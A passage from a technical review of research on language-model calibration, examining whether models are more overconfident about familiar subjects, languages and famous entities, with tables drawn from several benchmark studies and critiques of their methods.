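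|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 24.7 | 29.6 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 27.1 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 18.4 | 36.6 |

Five of the six models were worst calibrated in the low-resource languages. The exception, LLaMA3, was far better calibrated in English than elsewhere, but slightly worse in the other high-resource languages than in the low-resource ones. That slight difference depends on including Chinese and Yoruba, in which LLaMA3 was close to guessing. Without them, its calibration error averages 21.3 points in high-resource languages and 26.0 in low-resource ones.

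Several of the other figures are unreliable. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right and DeepSeek 1.1% of the Korean ones, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Some of the ECEs also can't come from the usual formula. Almost all of Mistral's Bengali answers were wrong, so its Brier score of 0.117 is roughly its mean squared confidence. That limits its mean confidence, and therefore its ECE, to about 34 points, but the reported ECE is 49.7. Weighting every confidence bin equally, however few answers it held, would produce a number like that.

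The direction of the error also differed between models. Aya was overconfident in every language, with an average confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy below 50%. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English:

| LLaMA3 | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| Other languages | 41.2% | 34.5% | 37.8% | 31.5% |

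LLaMA3's worse calibration in less familiar languages was therefore due to underconfidence, not overconfidence. Some of this underconfidence may come from the answer format. Confidence here is the highest probability given to any of the four answer letters, which would be at least 25% if those four probabilities added up to 100%. LLaMA3's average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, so it must have given some probability to other tokens.

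LLaMA3's confidence in its wrong answers was also about 13 points higher in English than in other languages. This fits the hypothesis, but the model was also 20 points more accurate in English, which would produce such a gap even in a well-calibrated model. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in English, where it was 24 points higher for right answers, compared with 6 points higher in other languages.

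On a reading test covering 122 language variants, LLaMA3 separated right answers from wrong ones better in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl's web pages (a rank correlation of 0.66). ECE followed that share less closely. It was 2.1 points in Lao, where the model got 32.5% right, and 13.4 points in German, where it got 86.8% right. A model can be well calibrated in a language it barely knows if it is nearly guessing and its confidence is similarly low.

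### Mandarin wording and European languages

Models can also express confidence in words, and the amount of training text predicts this kind of overconfidence even less well. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five high-resource languages and had them express some degree of certainty in each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as being "100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, between 15% and 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

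Scarce training data is an unlikely explanation for Mandarin, which has a great deal of training text. GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. Linguists have found that Mandarin speakers also tend to use more strong expressions. If a model words most of its answers strongly, those answers will include most of its errors. For the two Llama models, German had the highest rate of the four languages with published figures, and the models were also least accurate in German.

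People also interpret expressions of certainty differently across languages. In Terranova and colleagues' study, Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as less confident than speakers of the other languages did. A strongly worded error in Japanese may therefore convey less certainty than its English translation.

Differences in calibration among European languages can be too small to measure. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) describes three decision models that Imam's company built for 27 European languages. On parallel questions in 26 of them, the largest model's overconfidence gap had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, while chance alone would produce about 1.4 with 400 questions per language. The gap varied more across sources of questions, from −7.1 to +9.1 points. All three models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident when judging whether sentences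 were grammatical.

Imam concludes that a model needs recalibrating more when it moves to a new task than when it moves to a new language. This may hold for European languages, but the parallel questions tested only reading and topic classification. The results from Du and colleagues are compatible with Imam's. They found that the gap grew little on the same two tests (by 1.7 and 0.1 points) and much more on knowledge questions. Their results for German, French, Spanish and Russian also differ by only about half a point, which is too little for Imam's samples to have detected.

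### Command of a language and knowledge of a subject

These comparisons vary how well a model handles a language, while the hypothesis is about how much training data it had on a subject. A model trained on thousands of English pages about chemistry doesn't lose what it learned when someone asks about chemistry in Tamil. It may misinterpret the question or have trouble expressing the answer, but an expert answering questions outside their field has no close equivalent of either problem.

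There is good evidence that much of a model's knowledge remains available when it is questioned in a language with less training data. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on mathematics examples in English, and none in Tamil, its accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) tested models in 22 languages. Having the models reason in English, while the question stayed in its original language, closed the gap between low- and high-resource languages in how well the models' uncertainty could be estimated. Alfarano and colleagues infer that the models mostly understood the questions, and that the difficulty was in generating text in the low-resource language.

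A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and confidence is normally measured at the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that for most languages other than English, the probabilities at a slightly earlier layer were better calibrated. They suggest that the earlier layers represent meaning in a way that languages share, while the final layer is adapted to producing English.

Translated questions show how overconfidence changes when a model finds the same content harder, but they provide little evidence about the effect of familiarity with the content itself. To separate the effects of language and subject, researchers could ask about Tamil and English literature in both languages. If the model were equally accurate about both literatures but more overconfident about English literature in either language, familiarity with the subject would be a plausible cause. *MlingConf* (2024)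 partly does this by testing questions about subjects specific to particular languages separately from general questions.

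## When a model is wrong, is it surer about famous names?

Questions about individual films, people and places come closer to testing familiarity with the content itself than translated questions do, and they provide the strongest support for the hypothesis. Several models are surer of a wrong answer when it names something well known or closely linked to the question. But the effect varies a lot between models and kinds of question, and some of the most striking figures result from how researchers built the tests.

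### Films, songs and birthplaces

Ni and colleagues drew their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked who directed each of 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. The six models date from 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Averaging the results over the models gives these figures, with confidence on errors coming from a separate run:

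| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 52.9% | 86.9% | 34.0 points | 78.0% |
| Song performers | 31.4% | 83.5% | 52.1 points | 77.5% |
| Players' birthplaces | 12.9% | 75.7% | 62.8 points | 74.1% |

As in most comparisons of subjects, the gap was smallest where the models were most accurate. The models were only 4 points more confident in their errors about films than in their errors about birthplaces, although their accuracy differed by 40 points. A calibrated model's confidence in its errors would have differed far more. These models were highly confident in their errors on all three sets.

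The researchers also compared each wrong answer with the true one, and report that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named a more popular entity. For the five models other than ChatGPT, the range was 44% to 64% on films and songs, and 69% to 79% on birthplaces. A model that replaced the true director with another picked at random from the same list would name a more popular one about half the time, so the figures for films and songs are weaker evidence than they seem.

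When ChatGPT got a player's birthplace wrong, it tended to name a more famous city. The cities it named had Wikipedia pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces. Its 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different places. Guessing a large city is sensible because more players come from large cities, and it is overconfident only if the model is too sure of the guess. When ChatGPT got a film's director wrong, it tended to name a less famous one. The directors it named had pages in a median of 5 languages, compared with 21 for the true directors.

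### Confidence in the wrong answers

A famous director tends to have famous films, and their names appear together in more documents. To separate these influences, Ni and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together once others are held constant. They ranked the answers by confidence, by the co-occurrence of the film and the named director, by the popularity of the film and by the popularity of the director. They then predicted each answer's confidence rank from the two popularity ranks, did the same for its co-occurrence rank, and correlated what the predictions had missed:

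partial correlation = correlation of (confidence rank − predicted rank) with (co-occurrence rank − predicted rank)

Suppose a model gives two wrong answers about equally famous films and names equally famous directors, but only one of the directors appears in documents about the film. A positive partial correlation means that the model tends to be surer of that answer. The table gives the results for wrong answers in three of the models, with each measure controlled for the other two:

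| Questions | Model | Co-occurrence | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the film, song or player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | ChatGPT | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Films | Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Films | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Songs | ChatGPT | 0.66 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Songs | Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Songs | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Birthplaces | ChatGPT | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
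| Birthplaces | Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 |

ChatGPT was therefore surer of a wrong answer when the name had a real connection to the film or song, such as when it gave the producer instead of the director. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for 25% of the variation in confidence ranks that the other two measures leave unexplained, and a correlation of 0.66 accounts for 43%. For the Qwen2.5 models, the share was only about 4% to 6%. The fame of the name itself did not make ChatGPT surer, but it made the Qwen2.5 models somewhat surer.

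The link with co-occurrence disappeared for birthplaces. Ni and colleagues think this is because players and cities so rarely appear together that the counts hardly differ. They left the Qwen2.5 models out of this part because those models got fewer than 8% of the birthplaces right.

Larger models showed the same pattern. In the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the correlation between co-occurrence and confidence in wrong answers was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 on films, and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 on songs. These results cover one family of models from 2024, all much smaller than today's leading ones.

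The last column comes closest to measuring how familiar the subject is, because it concerns the film in the question rather than the name in the answer. With the other two measures held constant, models were barely surer of their errors when the film was more famous. This may understate the effect of fame, because a famous film appears in more documents alongside almost anyone connected with it, so controlling for co-occurrence removes part of that effect.

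Some of ChatGPT's confident errors about films may be correct answers. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the name in the database, so a co-director missing from Wikidata or the singer of another version of a song would count as wrong. Such answers would combine a strong link with high confidence. ChatGPT got 94% of the films right, which left only 828 errors in the analysis, so a modest number of these cases could raise the correlation.

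Even if the grading were accurate, a more basic problem would remain. Even a calibrated model is surer of its errors on subjects where it is usually right, as the example with two subjects showed. On films and songs, co-occurrence between the question and the true answer was generally among the best predictors of whether a model answered correctly. A calibrated model would therefore be more confident in strongly linked names, and some of those names would still be wrong. The correlations show that confidence rises with familiarity, but not that it rises more than it should. The evidence of overconfidence is how high confidence on errors was overall. Ni and colleagues stress that their results are correlational.

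### Choosing between famous and obscure options

Researchers can vary popularity directly by changing the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Abdallah and colleagues did this in PopMCQ, a benchmark of 12,210 questions from four existing collections. GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured the popularity of each suggestion by Wikipedia page views. They then gave each question six sets of options. The table shows average accuracy over 22 open models and the four collections, along with the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option.

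| Set | Wrong options | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Three at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| Popular | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Graded | One each of high, medium and low popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | −0.57 |
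| Obscure | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
| None of the above | The most popular and the two least popular, with "none of the above" as the right answer | 14.5% | −0.48 |

Abdallah and colleagues report that token-probability confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. At face value, this is what the hypothesis predicts, because the models were about as confident when they chose famous names, even though those choices were almost always wrong.

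Much of the fall comes from how the test is designed. In three of the six sets, the right answer is always the least popular option. Suppose the right answer has a popularity of 0.2 and the wrong ones have 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Take a model whose choices don't depend on popularity, and which picks the right answer 44% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its low-popularity choices will all be right and its high-popularity choices all wrong. The correlation of −0.88 has the same cause.

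Results for MuSiQue with the popular options fit this explanation. Each question in this collection requires combining several facts. Accuracy was 46% when models chose an option of low popularity, 57% for medium and 3.5% for high. At medium popularity, accuracy almost equalled confidence, with both at about 57%. Accuracy was low in the high-popularity group, which contained hardly any right answers. Popularity was scaled so that the most popular option in each question scored 1, and only 4.2% of MuSiQue's right answers scored above 0.7.

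Two of the paper's headline figures have the same weakness. The paper reports that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in its most adversarial setting. That figure is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue, where every wrong option was popular. The model got 69% of those questions wrong, and it also got 69% wrong with random options. The paper also reports that 99.8% of errors on one group of questions went to an option more popular than the correct answer, but all the wrong options for those questions were more popular than the correct answer.

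### The same questions with different wrong options

A fairer test is whether models do worse, or become more overconfident, when the same questions come with famous wrong options instead of obscure ones. Averaging the published results over the 22 open models makes this comparison possible for MuSiQue and for EntityQuestions, a larger collection of simple questions about people, places and works:

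| Collection | Wrong options | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Obscure | 44.6% | 55.2% | 10.6 points |
| EntityQuestions | Popular | 51.0% | 59.0% | 8.0 points |
| MuSiQue | Obscure | 36.5% | 52.3% | 15.8 points |
| MuSiQue | Popular | 36.9% | 54.3% | 17.4 points |

On MuSiQue, famous wrong options made models 2 points more confident but not noticeably more accurate, which slightly supports the hypothesis. On EntityQuestions, they raised accuracy more than confidence, so the gap between the two shrank. All 22 models did better on EntityQuestions with famous wrong options than with random ones, and Phi-2 improved from 45.5% to 67.9%. Abdallah and colleagues explain that a very famous name with little connection to the question can be easier to rule out than a less famous one that fits.

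The comparison is weaker than the researchers intended because they used the random options whenever GPT-4o had not suggested enough obscure names. In a truly obscure set, the chosen option can never be more popular than the right answer. On MuSiQue it was 0.026 more popular on average, so many questions must have had random options. The real difference between famous and obscure options could be larger than the table shows.

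Abdallah and colleagues also report that when models missed a question with popular options, they got it right 29% of the time with obscure options, and conclude that those errors were not due to lack of knowledge. But at least as many answers went from right to wrong. On MuSiQue, the published figures imply that 17.4% of answers went from wrong to right when obscure options replaced popular ones, and 17.7% went from right to wrong. On EntityQuestions, the shares were 14.2% and 20.6%. Models that are partly guessing will change many answers whenever the options change.

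Commercial models provide better evidence that famous names attract wrong choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.1% of the MuSiQue questions right with random options, 58.7% with popular ones and 67.3% with obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. With 874 questions, these gaps between popular and obscure options are unlikely to be due to chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, also fell from 70.1% with random options to 64.5% with popular ones. But the researchers recorded only the letters these models chose, so the results don't show whether the models were surer of the famous names.

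### Questions a model can answer without options

To rule out ignorance, Abdallah and colleagues had five open models answer the MuSiQue questions without any options. They then looked only at the questions that each model had answered correctly, and gave it the popular options. The models chose the right answer only about half the time:

| Model | Right without options | Right with popular options, all questions | Right with popular options, known answers only |
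|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5% | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29.5% | 31.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.2% | 33.6% | 33.5% |

The models had produced these answers themselves, yet they failed surprisingly often to recognise them in a list. But the study doesn't report how they did on the same questions with random or obscure options, so the multiple-choice format may be to blame instead of the famous names. Gemma 2 9B did no better on questions it could answer than on the whole set, although its average confidence was 83%. It seems to have had trouble choosing a letter, whatever the options were.

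The questions with "none of the above" as the right answer better isolate the effect of fame, because all three named options are wrong. In one summary of the results, models chose the most popular name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%. The two obscure names shared the other 55%, or about 27% each, so models preferred the famous name, but not overwhelmingly.

These questions are also the most direct test of whether models are surer of famous names when they are wrong. Some models almost never chose "none of the above", so nearly all their answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, seven models got fewer than 4% of these questions right. In all seven, confidence rose with the popularity of the chosen name, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.22. On EntityQuestions, six models got fewer than 4% right, and their correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. These models were at most slightly surer of their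 errors when the name was famous. All of them have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently.

### Certain errors about known facts

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, take a different approach to familiarity. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, as evidence that it had learned the answers. They then asked each question again after an introduction that should not have mattered, either a child asking for help with a school project or two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a test. The model sometimes answered incorrectly after these introductions.

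The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. For each measure, they set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. Instruction-tuned models were surer of these errors. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of Mistral 7B's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 90%. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

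Any imperfect measure of certainty will leave some errors above the threshold, but the same questions tended to cause these errors under both introductions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either introduction did so under both. Sets of the same size drawn at random from the model's errors overlapped by less than 4%. Something about particular questions makes the model confidently wrong, even though it can answer them correctly.

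It is unknown whether that something is familiarity, because Simhi and colleagues did not measure how popular the wrong answers were. They also left errors about facts the models do not know to later work. Their results therefore show that knowing a fact doesn't prevent a confident error about it, but not that such errors are more confident than errors about unknown facts.

### Businesses, events and species that do not exist

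Researchers can use invented names to test whether a familiar setting makes a model accept something false, much as the psychologists tested people with invented terms. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had language models make up names for businesses, events and products, and checked by web search that none existed. They set the businesses in 90 cities and the events in 90 countries, and sorted these places into three groups by how often their names appear in books. One question was about a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. A model failed if it treated the invented thing as real.

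The paper contradicts itself on how the place mattered. It first says that models' acceptance of inventions was "lowest" in places of middling frequency. It then says that models refuse less and hallucinate more in those same places because they know enough about them to be unsure what they don't know. That explanation makes sense only if "lowest" should read "highest". In that case, models accepted the most inventions in moderately familiar places and fewer in the most familiar ones, which counts against the hypothesis. If "lowest" is correct, models accepted more inventions in both very familiar and obscure places than in middling ones. Acceptance doesn't rise steadily with familiarity in either version. The test also measures acceptance, not the probability a model would assign to the thing being real.

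The researchers made a second set of invented names by recombining parts of real names of plants, animals, bacteria and medicines. One was an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". All 13 models accepted these names more often than the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the others, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11% and 2%. Familiar parts may make a false name more believable. But the recombined names also came from fields with vast numbers of obscure real species and drugs, where failing to recognise a name is weaker evidence that it is invented.

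The same benchmark includes questions about real things, based on Wikipedia pages sorted by how central they are in the network of links between pages. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often about the most obscure pages. Llama 3.1 405B declined to answer more often when the page was obscure, and the share of its attempted answers that were wrong stayed fairly constant. It seems to have offset its weaker knowledge of obscure pages by guessing less.

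## At the same confidence, are familiar answers right less often?

Models can be more confident in familiar answers, including wrong ones, without being overconfident about them if those answers are also right more often. The hypothesis holds only if familiar answers are right less often than unfamiliar answers given with the same confidence.

### The test

Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and f a measure of familiarity, such as the fame of the film in the question or its co-occurrence with the named director. The excess of confidence over accuracy is

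excess(c, f) = c − P(correct | confidence = c, familiarity = f)

The hypothesis predicts that at any given c, the excess grows with f. The table uses invented figures for answers given with 80% confidence:

| Illustrative case | Familiar answers right | Unfamiliar answers right | Excess, familiar | Excess, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis holds | 65% | 78% | 15 points | 2 points |
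| Calibrated throughout | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Equally overconfident | 65% | 65% | 15 points | 15 points |
| The reverse holds | 78% | 60% | 2 points | 20 points |

This test doesn't hold difficulty constant. Familiar questions are usually easier, so the hard-easy effect could hide any extra confidence that familiarity adds on equally hard questions. But the test can still show whether a user should trust "80% confident" less when the subject is well known.

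### Correcting confidence with co-occurrence

Ni and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. One version received only the model's confidence. Another also received the co-occurrence of the two names, such as the film and the director the model had named. The researchers trained each network on half of a model's answers to one set of questions and tested it on the other half. If the model had got fewer than 25% or more than 75% right, they first discarded wrong or right answers at random until the two were equally common. The results are averages over six models and three sets of questions:

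| Correction | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 points | 0.839 | 0.322 |
| Confidence only | 5.2 points | 0.840 | 0.158 |
| Confidence and co-occurrence | 5.0 points | 0.877 | 0.123 |

Most of the calibration error disappeared without any information about coverage. Adding co-occurrence hardly changed ECE, which pools familiar and unfamiliar answers, but it improved discrimination, as measured by AUROC. A network that receives only confidence must treat answers with the same confidence alike, so it can do little to improve their ranking. The higher AUROC means that co-occurrence helped separate right answers from wrong ones with similar confidence. AUROC rose by about as much when the researchers kept all the answers.

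These results don't show the direction of the effect, but co-occurrence was much higher for right answers. In Llama 3 8B's answers about films, the median was 11 documents for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. At equal confidence, then, frequently paired answers are probably right more often, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### Right and wrong answers at similar confidence

A more direct comparison supports this inference. Ni and colleagues divided each open model's answers into quarters by confidence. Within each quarter, they subtracted the mean co-occurrence of wrong answers from that of right ones, and did the same for the fame of the named answer, counted in Wikipedia languages. Positive figures mean that right answers scored higher:

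| Measure | Questions | Least confident quarter | Second | Third | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence (documents) | Films | +9.7 | +11.1 | +15.4 | +16.0 |
| Co-occurrence (documents) | Songs | +15.6 | +31.9 | +28.7 | +11.6 |
| Co-occurrence (documents) | Birthplaces | +3.8 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| Fame of answer (languages) | Films | 0.0 | −3.3 | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| Fame of answer (languages) | Songs | +24.1 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +12.6 |
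| Fame of answer (languages) | Birthplaces | +27.9 | +43.0 | +32.2 | +14.2 |

Right answers had higher co-occurrence than wrong ones in 43 of 45 comparisons within individual models. Each quarter covers a range of confidence, so right answers may also have been slightly more confident within it, and a few very common pairs can raise an average. Even so, the direction is consistent. In four of the five open models, the median wrong director appeared in no Wikipedia document with the film, so at least half of those models' errors don't fit the idea that the model named someone strongly linked to the film.

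The results for fame partly support the hypothesis. When Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered questions about films, the directors in their wrong answers were more famous than those in equally confident right answers in seven of eight comparisons, by 6 to 13 languages. Across all confidence levels, however, the median right answer was more famous than the median wrong one. Fame therefore seems to have raised these two models' confidence more than it should have. In the three Qwen2.5 models, the difference was small and usually went the other way.

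For birthplaces, right answers named more famous places than wrong answers did in all eight comparisons, by 11 to 48 languages. At the same confidence, an answer naming a large city was therefore more likely to be right than one naming a small town. Lowering confidence in famous answers would have made the models' confidence less accurate here.

### Why films look worse in the balanced samples

One result from the correction experiments seems to favour the hypothesis. In the balanced samples, ECE before correction was 38.7 points for films, 35.5 for songs and 32.6 for birthplaces. This reverses the order of the overconfidence gaps in the full sets, where films had the smallest. Accuracy was close to 50% in all three balanced sets, so balancing might seem to have removed the difference in difficulty and revealed more overconfidence about films.

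The balancing could produce much of this difference by itself. ChatGPT got 94.2% of the films right with an average confidence of 98.6%, a gap of 4.4 points. If right answers are discarded until its accuracy falls to 50%, those figures imply an average confidence of at least 88%. The gap grows to at least 38 points, although the model's confidence in each answer hasn't changed. For birthplaces, the researchers had to discard wrong answers from five of the six models, which raised those models' accuracy from 13% or less to 50% and made them look less overconfident.

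The type of answer also differs, and averaging confidence over tokens can give directors' names higher scores than short city names. The comparison within quarters of confidence is better evidence because it compares answers to the same kind of question.

### Famous and obscure subjects

Co-occurrence measures how well the training data covers a fact, but the hypothesis is about how well it covers the subject. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the hypothesis in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked models about the birth dates of 10,000 people, the founders of 10,000 businesses and the composers of 9,419 songs, and measured the fame of each person, business or song by how many Wikipedia pages linked to it. They measured each model's confidence by asking it for a probability or by checking how well its repeated answers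 agreed.

At the same confidence, answers about famous subjects tended to be right more often than average and answers about obscure ones less often. So the models were more overconfident about obscure subjects, again the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers show this only in plots that combine the three kinds of question, so some of the difference could come from the kind of question instead of fame. But Mistral 7B was also better calibrated for famous people in a plot of birth dates alone. A famous person's birth date also tends to appear in more documents, so the comparison doesn't test obscure facts about famous subjects. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

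Chen and colleagues call the error that average calibration hides "grouping loss". Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of answers about famous and obscure people, and gets 90% of the first group and 70% of the second right. Its average accuracy is 80%, so its calibration error is zero. But each group's accuracy is 10 points from the average, which gives a grouping loss of 0.1², or 0.01. The Brier score has three parts:

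Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if confidence matched the true probability for every question.

Ordinary recalibration may not reduce grouping loss. For Mistral 7B's answers about composers, it reduced calibration loss from 0.0384 to 0.0018, but estimated grouping loss rose from 0.0095 to 0.0114. Recalibrating separately within eight groups of similar questions reduced estimated grouping loss to zero. Chen and colleagues' estimate is only a lower bound, so some grouping loss may have remained.

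*I-CALM* (2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. It also found lower calibration error (ECE) and Brier scores on common facts than on rare ones. These are overall scores, so they don't show how often equally confident answers were right. Du and colleagues' thresholds come closer to showing this, since answers that met the same threshold were right less often in Tamil than in English.

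### Dividing out fame

If familiar answers were generally less reliable than their confidence suggests, reducing the confidence of famous answers should help. Abdallah and colleagues developed a method of this kind, PopDebias, for multiple-choice questions. They treat the probability that a model gives to option i as the product of a preference for famous names, πᵢ, and a belief that doesn't depend on fame, φᵢ:

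pᵢ ∝ πᵢ × φᵢ

Dividing pᵢ by πᵢ would recover the belief. PopDebias approximates this by multiplying each probability by a weight that falls with fame, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%:

wᵢ = 1 − b × (fame of option i / fame of the most famous option)

The number b sets the strength of the correction. A small regression model estimates b for each question from features such as how much the options differ in fame and how confident the language model is in its first choice. It learns from questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data, to predict how much more famous the language model's choice is than the right answer. A final step moves all the probabilities towards 25%, which lowers confidence without changing the choice.

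The researchers work through an example in which b is 0.732 and the right answer is C. These are the figures before the final step:

| Option | Fame | Original probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 27% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21% |

The correction changes the model's choice from A to C, which would have been a mistake if A had been right. A fixed penalty on fame would cause this mistake whenever the famous option is right and the model's preference for it is too weak to outweigh the penalty. PopDebias therefore needs a small b when fame is a useful clue.

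The gains depend heavily on how popular the wrong options are. Across 22 models, average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 75.8% with popular wrong options, from 42.5% to 49.6% with random ones, and from 43.3% to 45.8% with obscure ones. The first gain is much less impressive than it looks, because a model could score 100% on that set by always choosing the least famous option without reading the question.

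The random options make a fairer test, but they also favour a penalty on fame. Abdallah and colleagues had asked GPT-4o for mostly well-known or moderately known wrong answers, while more than half of the right answers in EntityQuestions, the largest collection, scored below 0.1 out of 1 for fame. When wrong answers are more famous than right ones, a penalty would tend to help even if the model had no preference for famous names. The small gain with obscure options shows that PopDebias can avoid doing harm when the right answer tends to be the more famous one, but not that famous answers generally deserve less confidence.

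Warning models that popular options might be wrong had inconsistent effects. On the MuSiQue questions with popular wrong options, the warning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

### Calibration within topics

Calibrating each topic separately avoids assuming that familiarity always makes confidence too high or too low. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied an existing method of this kind to language models. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group g in a chosen collection, as well as overall:

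P(correct | confidence = c, answer belongs to g) = c

Groups can overlap, so a question might be in both "mathematics" and "high-school level". If the groups are levels of familiarity, the requirement is that the excess in the fixed-confidence test be zero at every level. Detommaso and colleagues illustrate why this requirement is needed with confidence scores that are too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. These errors can cancel out, leaving the scores perfectly calibrated on average.

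A common algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared error, weighted by its share of the answers. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, then repeats until the error in every group is small. The correction can be wrong for very small groups, because their observed accuracy depends partly on chance.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested whether topics are the right groups to use. The model they tested, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning before answering. They grouped its answers by topic, based on the meaning of the questions, and also by ten features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated several answers as plausible.

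Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out even within a topic. After correction by topic, computer-security answers in the 70–80% confidence range looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning and 90.6% when it had not, although average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

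The table gives Brier scores on questions not used to fit the corrections, so lower is better:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall confidence only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning features | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

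Once the correction used reasoning features, adding topics improved it by only 0.001 or 0.002 on three of the four sets, which is less than the margins of error. On those questions, the model's reasoning was more informative about its errors than the topic was.

PopQA was the exception, where adding topics to the reasoning features lowered the Brier score by about 13% and reduced the average calibration error within topics, measured as a squared distance, from 0.032 to 0.012. PopQA asks for single facts about entities, many of them obscure, and Qwen3-8B got only 21% right. Its topics may differ in coverage, but they may also differ in the kind of fact requested, such as professions or birthplaces. Fedorova and colleagues didn't rank the topics by coverage, so the result doesn't show whether the model was more overconfident about the familiar ones.

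Topic corrections can also fail on a different set of questions. When the researchers fitted them on MMLU and applied them to PopQA, the Brier score rose from 0.382 to 0.468, which is worse than with no correction. Corrections based on reasoning features lowered it to 0.245.

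## Why would familiarity raise a model's confidence?

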